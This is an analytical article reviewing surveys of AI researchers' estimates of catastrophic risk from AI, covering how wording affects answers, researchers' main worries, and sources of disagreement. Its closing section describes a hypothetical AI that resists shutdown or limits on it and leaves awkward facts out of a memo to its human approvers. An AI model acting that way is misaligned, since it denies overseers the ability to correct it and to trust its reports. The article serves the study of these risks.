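AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to its questions to cover futures in which some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% is for literal extinction. Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations in AI Impacts' FAQ. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

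*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives the 2023 result as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". It leaves out that the question also covered disempowerment and that the median was 5%, and it uses the version of the question with the fewest answers. Directly below, it lists personal estimates by well-known figures, from under 0.01% to 99.9%, as if they had all answered the same question, which they probably hadn't. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who talk about the probability of "doom" mean that everyone dies, while others use the word more broadly.

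By autumn 2026, several unrelated figures of about 10% were circulating. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) refers to a personal estimate by one Anthropic researcher, who put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. That is a far more alarming claim than ESPAI's 10%, which has no time limit and includes outcomes in which no one dies. The article's opening summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers" in the plural and changes the next ten years to "this decade".

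*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's general question. It compares their answers with those of the 1,321 people who answered it in 2023, whose median was 5%. But the models' estimates look no higher than the researchers' median from the 2024 wave, which AI Impacts had published two months before the paper.

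The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 published AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 9.7% of them, or ten people, expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term impact on humanity. This figure is the share of researchers who expect that outcome, not the probability that researchers assign to it.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on a Czech technology site, accurately summarizes the 2024 wave of ESPAI in three sentences. It gives the mean, the median, the date of the fieldwork and the number of answers, and notes that the question covers more than extinction.

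### How much the wording matters

In ESPAI, small changes in wording affected the answers. Any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so the version about control should get lower estimates than the general version, but it got higher ones in both years. In 2023 its median was 10%, against 5% for the general version, and its mean was 19.4%, against 16.2%. Chance would not easily produce a gap this large in groups of this size. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong made disaster easier to imagine.

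Respondents gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the next 100 years and 16.2% for all time, a smaller difference than one might expect. Either they think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

The format of a question also affects the answers. The same respondents gave a mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome and, later in the questionnaire, means of between 14% and 19% for extinction or disempowerment. One plausible reason is that the earlier question made them divide 100% among five outcomes, so a high figure for disaster left less for the other four. The medians were much closer together, which suggests that the format mainly lowered the highest answers.

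In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely the same five outcomes were, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Michael and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities. They asked language researchers in 2022 whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed.

The choice of question has a much larger effect on forecast dates. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. For "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast of 774 people reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. In the 2024 wave, the two dates were 2042 and 2098.

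These two milestones should arrive at about the same time, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ so much, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to choose a later date for all occupations.

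In the most extreme example, a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

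If AI researchers reacted in the same way, ESPAI's 5% would mean very little. Grace gives several reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ for thinking that they don't:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5.
- Many respondents wrote 10%, 50% or more, and these can't all be garbled versions of tiny numbers.
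- As far as Grace knew in October 2025, only one study had found the effect, and nobody had shown that the lower answers were the more accurate ones.
- If thinking about rare events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest ones, but in ESPAI they give somewhat higher ones.

The argument about whole numbers holds only if people have a definite estimate in mind before they see the question. Some surely do. Others may only feel that catastrophe is unlikely but possible, and 5% is a natural way to express that on a scale from 0 to 100. After reading about lightning strikes, they might express the same feeling as one in a million. The comparison with people who have thought more about the subject is also weaker evidence than it seems, because worry may have led them to think about it.

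People's estimates can be unstable when the subject is new to them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the arguments gave a higher probability after an hour of talk and discussion, and none gave a lower one.

AI Impacts could settle much of this by using the "1 in X" format, with and without the examples, for a random part of its next sample. Until someone tries that on AI researchers, the answers support the claim that most respondents don't regard the risk as negligible, but the 5% figure could be wrong by more than a point or two.

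### Objections to asking for probabilities

Some researchers object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He thinks that if a survey asks people to assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything, almost any answer can support an alarming conclusion.

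This criticism applies to the question with five outcomes, but not to the three about extinction or disempowerment, which don't include that assumption and got similar or higher answers. Respondents could also have written 0%, and if most had, the survey would have been a strong argument against alarm.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Only one version of the extinction question, the one about control, includes a mechanism. Other parts of the 2023 questionnaire were more specific, including one about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely of the eleven, and it was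 the only one with a median below 50%. That is a problem for anyone who uses ESPAI to argue that AI is dangerous, because a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction depends on systems that seek power.

Grace replied that extinction needn't displace other subjects, but that at least one survey should include a question about it. The questionnaire also covers more immediate problems, and half the respondents rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction.

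Critics also point to AI Impacts' funders, some of whom have supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. This is a good reply to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't address the milder concern that funders who care about extinction will tend to support organisations that ask about it, which makes surveys of AI researchers on other subjects harder to fund.

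The UCL team objects that probability questions treat AI researchers as forecasters. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, that experts in many fields have predicted badly, and that answers so far apart can't all be close to the truth. But they argue that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good. That is true when people make different mistakes that cancel out, but not when they make the same mistakes.

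There is some evidence that AI researchers as a group underestimate the speed of progress. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a best-selling novel, which meant the 2040s at the earliest. By September 2026, the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people already used AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. A mistake about mathematics doesn't show that the estimates of catastrophe are also wrong, but researchers who expected decades of slow progress may also have expected to have decades to make AI safe.

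The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more basic objection, that nobody has special knowledge of this subject. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof so that they don't become religious arguments. According to Axios, there is no scientific way to work out the odds. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no records of what happens when a species builds machines more intelligent than itself.

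Grace replies that policymakers already act on guesses, and also that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, it would be a good reason for everyone else to relax. The survey shows that it's false, even if every respondent's estimate is badly wrong.

Grace's reply is hard to rebut, but it supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from the survey. It treats the survey as a measure of opinion, and claims about opinion can be tested by asking more researchers. It doesn't justify using 5% or 10% to calculate how much a government should spend on AI safety, as one might use the probability of a flood. Grace largely agrees, calling the forecasts rough estimates that should lead to more careful study.

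### Forecasts from a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the experts for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, while AI Impacts invites everyone it can find on a list of authors. The institute also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions. Panel members answer repeatedly and explain their reasoning, so the panel probably attracts people who enjoy forecasting. Its members are not notably alarmist. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting about superintelligence.

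The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years. This definition includes disasters far short of extinction but, unlike ESPAI's question, excludes a future in which AI takes power from humanity without killing large numbers of people.

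The institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

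The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low base. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

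ESPAI's median of 5% for the next 100 years lies between the panel's 2% and 10%. Getting a single LEAP figure to compare with it requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is, but the panel's early figures on this are hard to interpret. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed out that respondents had judged which of three scenarios would best match reality, but the institute had reported their answers as the probability of each scenario. The institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the answers weren't probabilities, because the question asked what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in December 2030.

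Experts' estimates depend at least as much on how much harm the question specifies as on who answers it. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025 defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts gave at most 1% for the same date, but for an event that kills at least 800 times as many people as the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths.

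In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. AI specialists gave a median of 3%. Superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, gave 0.38%, about eight times lower. IDM mentions only a figure "near 3 per cent" and leaves out the superforecasters' estimate.

However, superforecasters don't give lower probabilities for every danger from AI. For the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, their median in 2026 was 70%, slightly above the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%.

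## What worries AI researchers most when no probability is asked for?

In 2024, the UCL team asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. O'Donovan and colleagues stress in their abstract that only 3% prioritized existential risk.

### Sorting 3,718 answers

The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and proposed 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51, including one for replies that didn't address the question. The team could assign each answer to up to three categories.

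| Category | Share of answers | What the answers were about |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Criminals or others using AI to do harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Public understanding | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships and social norms |
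| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each | Four separate categories of equal size |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | A few organisations controlling AI |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |

No single worry dominates. About fifty people wrote that nothing worried them, and nearly forty worried that progress in AI would stall.

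The most common kind of worry was about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Most of these answers were vague, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a particular use. Karanam sorted most of the answers and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. For example, the team's sample answer for "misuse" is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands", which another reader might have counted as malicious use. The paper doesn't report how often a second reader agreed with the first, so small differences between neighbouring categories mean little.

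### Is it really only 3%?

The 3.4% in the "existential risk" category are about 126 people. Four other categories may include people with similar fears. "Alignment and control" covers whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. "Advanced AI" covers superintelligent or sentient systems, and "safety" covers unspecified fears that AI is unsafe. "Disempowerment" covers the loss of human agency, which ESPAI's extinction question also mentions.

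| Categories counted | Largest possible share |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| and alignment and control | 7.4% |
| and advanced AI | 9.4% |
| and safety | 11.0% |
| and disempowerment | 12.0% |

The totals are upper limits because one answer could fall into several categories. An answer saying that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, for example, might fall into three of the five. If everyone in the other four categories was also in "alignment and control", the combined figure would be 4.0%, the lowest possible.

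The team's figures on misuse give some idea of the overlap. The four categories about use add up to 26.8%, but just under 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. With the same amount of overlap, the 12.0% for the advanced AI categories would shrink to about 11%. But those categories are closer in meaning and probably overlap more, so the true share could be 8% or 9%. The team could settle this by counting the answers in at least one of the five categories.

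Some of those answers have little to do with extinction. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that "the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches humans at most intellectual tasks).

On the other hand, "malicious use" may include some fears of catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all the AI leaders its journalists ask in private name a deadly pathogen made with AI's help as the risk that worries them most. These conversations aren't a survey, but they show how the categories can overlap. The UCL team would probably have put that answer under malicious use, while the general version of ESPAI's question covers extinction by any route that involves AI, including one caused by such a pathogen.

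Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions the larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI. "About one in ten" would be a fairer summary than 3% if worries about advanced AI getting out of control are understood broadly. About nine in ten researchers still named something else, so the team's main finding holds.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to probability estimates. But 51% of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, so some may have had something modest in mind. Even so, many researchers seem to expect very capable machines but worry more about other things. Of those who thought AGI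 inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

The UCL result is compatible with ESPAI's medians for extinction or similar disempowerment (5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024), although the two seem to clash.

A computer vision researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, probably long after she retires. She might also think fake videos already influence elections, and be sure there will be more of them next year. Her own field made them possible, and she knows of ways to detect them. She could honestly answer "5%" when AI Impacts asks her for a probability of extinction and "misinformation" when the UCL team asks what worries her most. How much people worry about something depends partly on how likely it is, but also on how soon they expect it and whether they can do anything about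 it.

One could object that her priorities are wrong. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause, so anyone who worried in proportion to expected harm would put extinction first.

Few researchers seem to worry in this way. In 2023, 47% of those who answered ESPAI's general question put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. If the UCL respondents held similar views, at most about a quarter of those who thought a catastrophe was that likely named anything in the five categories above. Either most researchers don't base their worries on expected harm, or many who write 10% don't fully believe it. Neither team asked the same people both questions, so we can't tell from their results which is right.

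*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 people who work on AI risk, came closer to doing this in late 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be by 2030, each rating only the risks they knew well. All of them then chose the three risks that concerned them most.

Their estimates and their worries didn't match. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals people didn't intend, at about 17%. (A catastrophe in this study can be purely financial, so this is far from a forecast of extinction.) Yet misalignment wasn't among the five most common concerns, which were:

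- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%);
- concentration of power (23.5%);
- disinformation and influence (22.1%);
- loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%);
- dangerous capabilities in AI systems (21.6%).

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity, perhaps partly because specialists rated severity while everyone chose concerns. The panel was also divided, and even the most common concern got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had picked three at random.

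### Benefits, industry and responsibility

According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the UCL respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later.

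Researchers and the public agreed more about harms. The UCL team also asked its respondents to tick any number of possible negative effects from a list used in a survey of the public. They most often chose misinformation (77%), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%), which were also the public's top three.

In the same survey, 77% of AI researchers recognised misinformation as a possible harm when they saw it on a list, and 9% named it unprompted when asked for their greatest worry. Either figure could be cited as the share who worry about misinformation. The 3.4% for existential risk also comes from unprompted answers, so it shouldn't be compared with percentages from lists.

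A majority of respondents agreed that the technology industry "plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research", but few named industry's influence as their greatest worry. The categories for power concentration, profit motives, technology companies and the state of AI research add up to at most 10.1%. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open-source, though the questionnaire didn't define the term. When asked how governments should change their AI funding, they favoured health care and education much more than military uses.

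Only one in four researchers thought companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

Two thirds agreed that the makers of AI systems should be held responsible for their systems' effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had expected researchers to blame users, as developers of other technologies have done. The open-text answers fit that expectation better, since so many were about misuse. The two results are compatible, because someone can worry about criminals misusing a tool and still think its makers should have made it harder to misuse. But people often agree with statements that sound conscientious, and "responsible" could have meant legal liability, professional blame or something milder.

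*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely. Researchers also want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which suggests that they welcome public views on how people use AI more than views on which research to do.

For nearly every risk, the Delphi panel's experts rated the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for addressing it. They thought users and the general public would suffer most but could do little to prevent the harm. Slattery, one of the study's organisers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives companies and governments little incentive to slow down, so laws and treaties may be necessary.

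### Differences between companies and universities

UCL respondents in companies and universities gave similar answers to most questions. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Support for requiring a creator's explicit permission before training a model on their work was also similar, at 47% among academics and 43% in industry. Similar shares of both groups thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists understand them best.

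Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%). Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The team compared groups on five characteristics, including sector and gender, across 51 categories, which allows about 250 comparisons. About a dozen would be statistically significant at the usual threshold even if the groups didn't differ. The paper also gives the same p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance), 0.00002, for three quite different comparisons, which looks like an error.

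The gender difference on bias is easier to believe, because 8% of women named it, compared with 4% of men. The difference also fits Pew Research Center's finding that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

We can infer little about frontier AI companies from the similarity between sectors. The UCL team's company respondents had all posted papers on arXiv, and a researcher at a bank or a small start-up counts as industry, as does one at OpenAI.

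### Surveys with fixed questions

Luye Bao surveyed American AI scientists in March and April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, for *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022). A total of 2,352 scientists rated the likelihood of five benefits of AI and five risks from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain").

The scientists thought the most likely risk was that AI would give some people too much power, which they rated 5.2 on average. Job losses followed at 5.0, then threats to personal liberties at 4.6 and greater inequality at 4.5. None of the ten items mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the survey didn't measure how worried they were about either.

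Bao compared the ratings with those of the American public in 2020. The two groups' ratings differed by at most 0.3 points on each risk. The scientists rated the benefits much higher than the public did, by as much as 1.5 points for strengthening the economy. The UCL team found the same pattern two years later with different questions, so AI researchers probably are more hopeful than the public while seeing much the same dangers.

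Bao and two colleagues later used these data to sort people into types, and O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results. The largest group of scientists (40.9%) was "ambivalent", meaning they expected both large benefits and large risks. Another 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent and 25.3% sceptical.

Pew Research Center surveyed its 1,013 American experts between August and October 2024. Its first 600 invitations brought very few responses. Pew then waited for the academic term to start, added a $25 gift card and rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. Unlike AI Impacts' vague invitation, the new invitation may have attracted people with strong views and increased non-response bias. About 13% of the 7,933 people Pew emailed took part.

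Of these experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. When Pew asked about specific worries one at a time, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, 55% about biased decisions, 37% about a loss of human connection and 25% about job losses. Similar shares of the public were this concerned about inaccurate information and bias, but 56% were this concerned about job losses.

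Misinformation ranks high in every survey that asked about it, whether people wrote their own answers, ticked boxes or rated each concern separately. The results on jobs are less consistent. The scientists in Bao's survey thought job losses likely, and jobs came fourth among the UCL respondents' greatest worries, but only a quarter of the experts Pew surveyed were very concerned. Researchers may expect AI to replace some workers but not see this as a disaster.

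The AAAI survey was part of a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) lists the AAAI report's 17 topics, from AI reasoning to ethics. According to the AAAI (2025) report, about a fifth of the survey's 475 respondents were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation.

People often cite two of its results. Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing AGI directly. The second question was loaded, because few people would openly reject an acceptable balance of risks and benefits.

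Respondents could also skip topics, and only 36% of them, or about 170 people, answered the questions for the report's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

### Have researchers' worries changed since 2024?

The UCL and Pew surveys are both more than two years old. Cybernews ran the most recent poll, of 103 researchers, between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech reports that 37.9% of them thought human misuse was the biggest danger from AI in the next ten years. Effects on society, such as concentrated power and economic disruption, were chosen by 28.2%, and misaligned AI by 20.4%.

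The difference between 4% in the UCL survey and 20% in the Cybernews survey isn't good evidence that worry about misaligned AI has risen sharply. The UCL respondents wrote whatever came to mind, while the Cybernews respondents seem to have chosen from a few broad options, and a short list raises the percentage for everything on it. The Cybernews figure of 20.4% also represents only 21 people. Even with a random sample, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 28%, and Cybernews used a convenience sample, which adds errors that this range doesn't include.

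In the poll, 39.2% wanted to slow down work on the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted to pause it, a total of 55%. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, 34% preferred a slower pace. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with only 103 people in the poll. But AI Impacts had asked which pace would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems. The poll also took place when warnings from current and former employees of AI companies were in the news, and people worried by them may have been more likely to respond.

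Opinions about AGI also differ between the two surveys. About 22% of the Cybernews respondents said that AGI already exists, and 52% said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. In the earlier AAAI survey, 76% doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. AI improved a lot between the surveys, so many researchers have probably changed their minds, but comparing these two polls can't show how many.

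A poll like this can show that some published researchers hold a view. At least 23 of them think AGI has arrived, so the belief isn't confined to company executives. Such a poll can also add a little weight to a result from better surveys. Misuse by people came first in the Cybernews poll, as it had in the UCL survey two years earlier, even though the questions differed.

The UCL team could measure change properly by putting the same open-text question to a new random sample of arXiv authors. With another 3,700 answers, a rise from 3.4% to 5% in the share naming existential risk would be clearly larger than chance could explain. Among 103 people, the same rise would be from three or four people to five, which could be chance.

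## Why do AI researchers disagree about the danger?

In the 2024 ESPAI survey, about half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power below 10%, while about a quarter put it at 25% or more. These people publish at the same conferences and read many of the same papers. Perhaps the more worried researchers know arguments that the others haven't heard, or both groups know the same arguments and judge them differently. Staff at the leading companies may also see things that outsiders can't, and worried people may choose different jobs from those who are less worried.

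### Knowledge of the arguments

Severin Field ran a survey to test the first idea during a fellowship in Cambridge, probably in the second half of 2024. Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Most had published at the NeurIPS conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on Field's fellowship. Of the 111 who answered, 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and no more than ten were safety researchers.

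Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways of checking and controlling systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
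| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

People can have an idea without knowing the term for it. Half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. And 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in the theory of machine learning.

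Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI, and the answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. In the other cluster, people who thought AI systems would have self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

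These are clusters of statements, though, and they don't show that researchers belong to two camps. A smooth range of opinion from calm to worried would produce the same correlations. Many people also held mixed views. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both.

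Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The largest correlation, −0.30, was between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that we can always turn AI off, and it accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known of the four concepts, had no correlation larger than 0.12 with any of the key beliefs. The handful of safety researchers alone could account for much of the pattern, since they use these terms at work and nearly all of them are worried.

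Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether reading about dangerous AI makes people worry or people who already worry are more likely to read about it. The same doubt applies to the higher estimates from ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject.

Field's survey tested whether reading a short text would change respondents' opinions. Each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Random assignment was the right method because it kept worried people from choosing the worrying texts. But with only about 20 people per text and less than five minutes of reading, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

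In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, explaining some arguments for concern and asking what they thought. According to *Interviews*, a web page that collects the transcripts, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The other five came through recommendations.

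Only 41% of the interviewees in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) had heard of AI alignment before. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the main argument about it valid, including 30 who were new to the term. That is roughly 53% of the newcomers and 63% of the others. Gates describes the link between familiarity and agreement as weak but fairly robust. If unfamiliarity explained the whole gap, telling every newcomer about alignment in advance would have persuaded about another one in ten of them.

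Gates emailed most of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. Half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed, so they may not have become more worried. People who had called the alignment argument valid were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the rest (about 60%).

### The reasons researchers give

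Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and not run out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into mathematics precisely enough for a machine to follow them as intended.

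The second argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down or limiting it. If the AI chief executive needed human approval for its plans, for example, it might write a memo that left out the awkward facts.

Researchers were split on both arguments, and the same person often expressed both views. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. At least 15 did both for the second argument. Many researchers seem to have been forming their views as they talked, which is another reason to be careful with a single number from a questionnaire.

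Some objections to the first argument came up repeatedly:

- researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI;
- people have alignment problems too, which puts a limit on how bad this one can be;
- developers will test systems and fix faults before releasing them;
- nobody will give a system an objective that leads to such behaviour;
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

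The usual replies to the second argument were that designers wouldn't create such an incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem, which was also the top worry in the UCL survey two years later.

Few of these objections depend on AI remaining weak. Three quarters of the interviewees said AGI would arrive eventually, though many thought it would take more than 50 years. The objections are mostly predictions that competent people will notice problems and fix them in time. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests instead that most people in machine learning have no firm belief that AI will go well, but assume it will until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. This is one observer's impression, but it fits the first objection,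 which people can make without any idea of the solution.

Some of the best-known people in the debate disagree about similar things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the points each disagreement rested on. About 40% of these points were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values.

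The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

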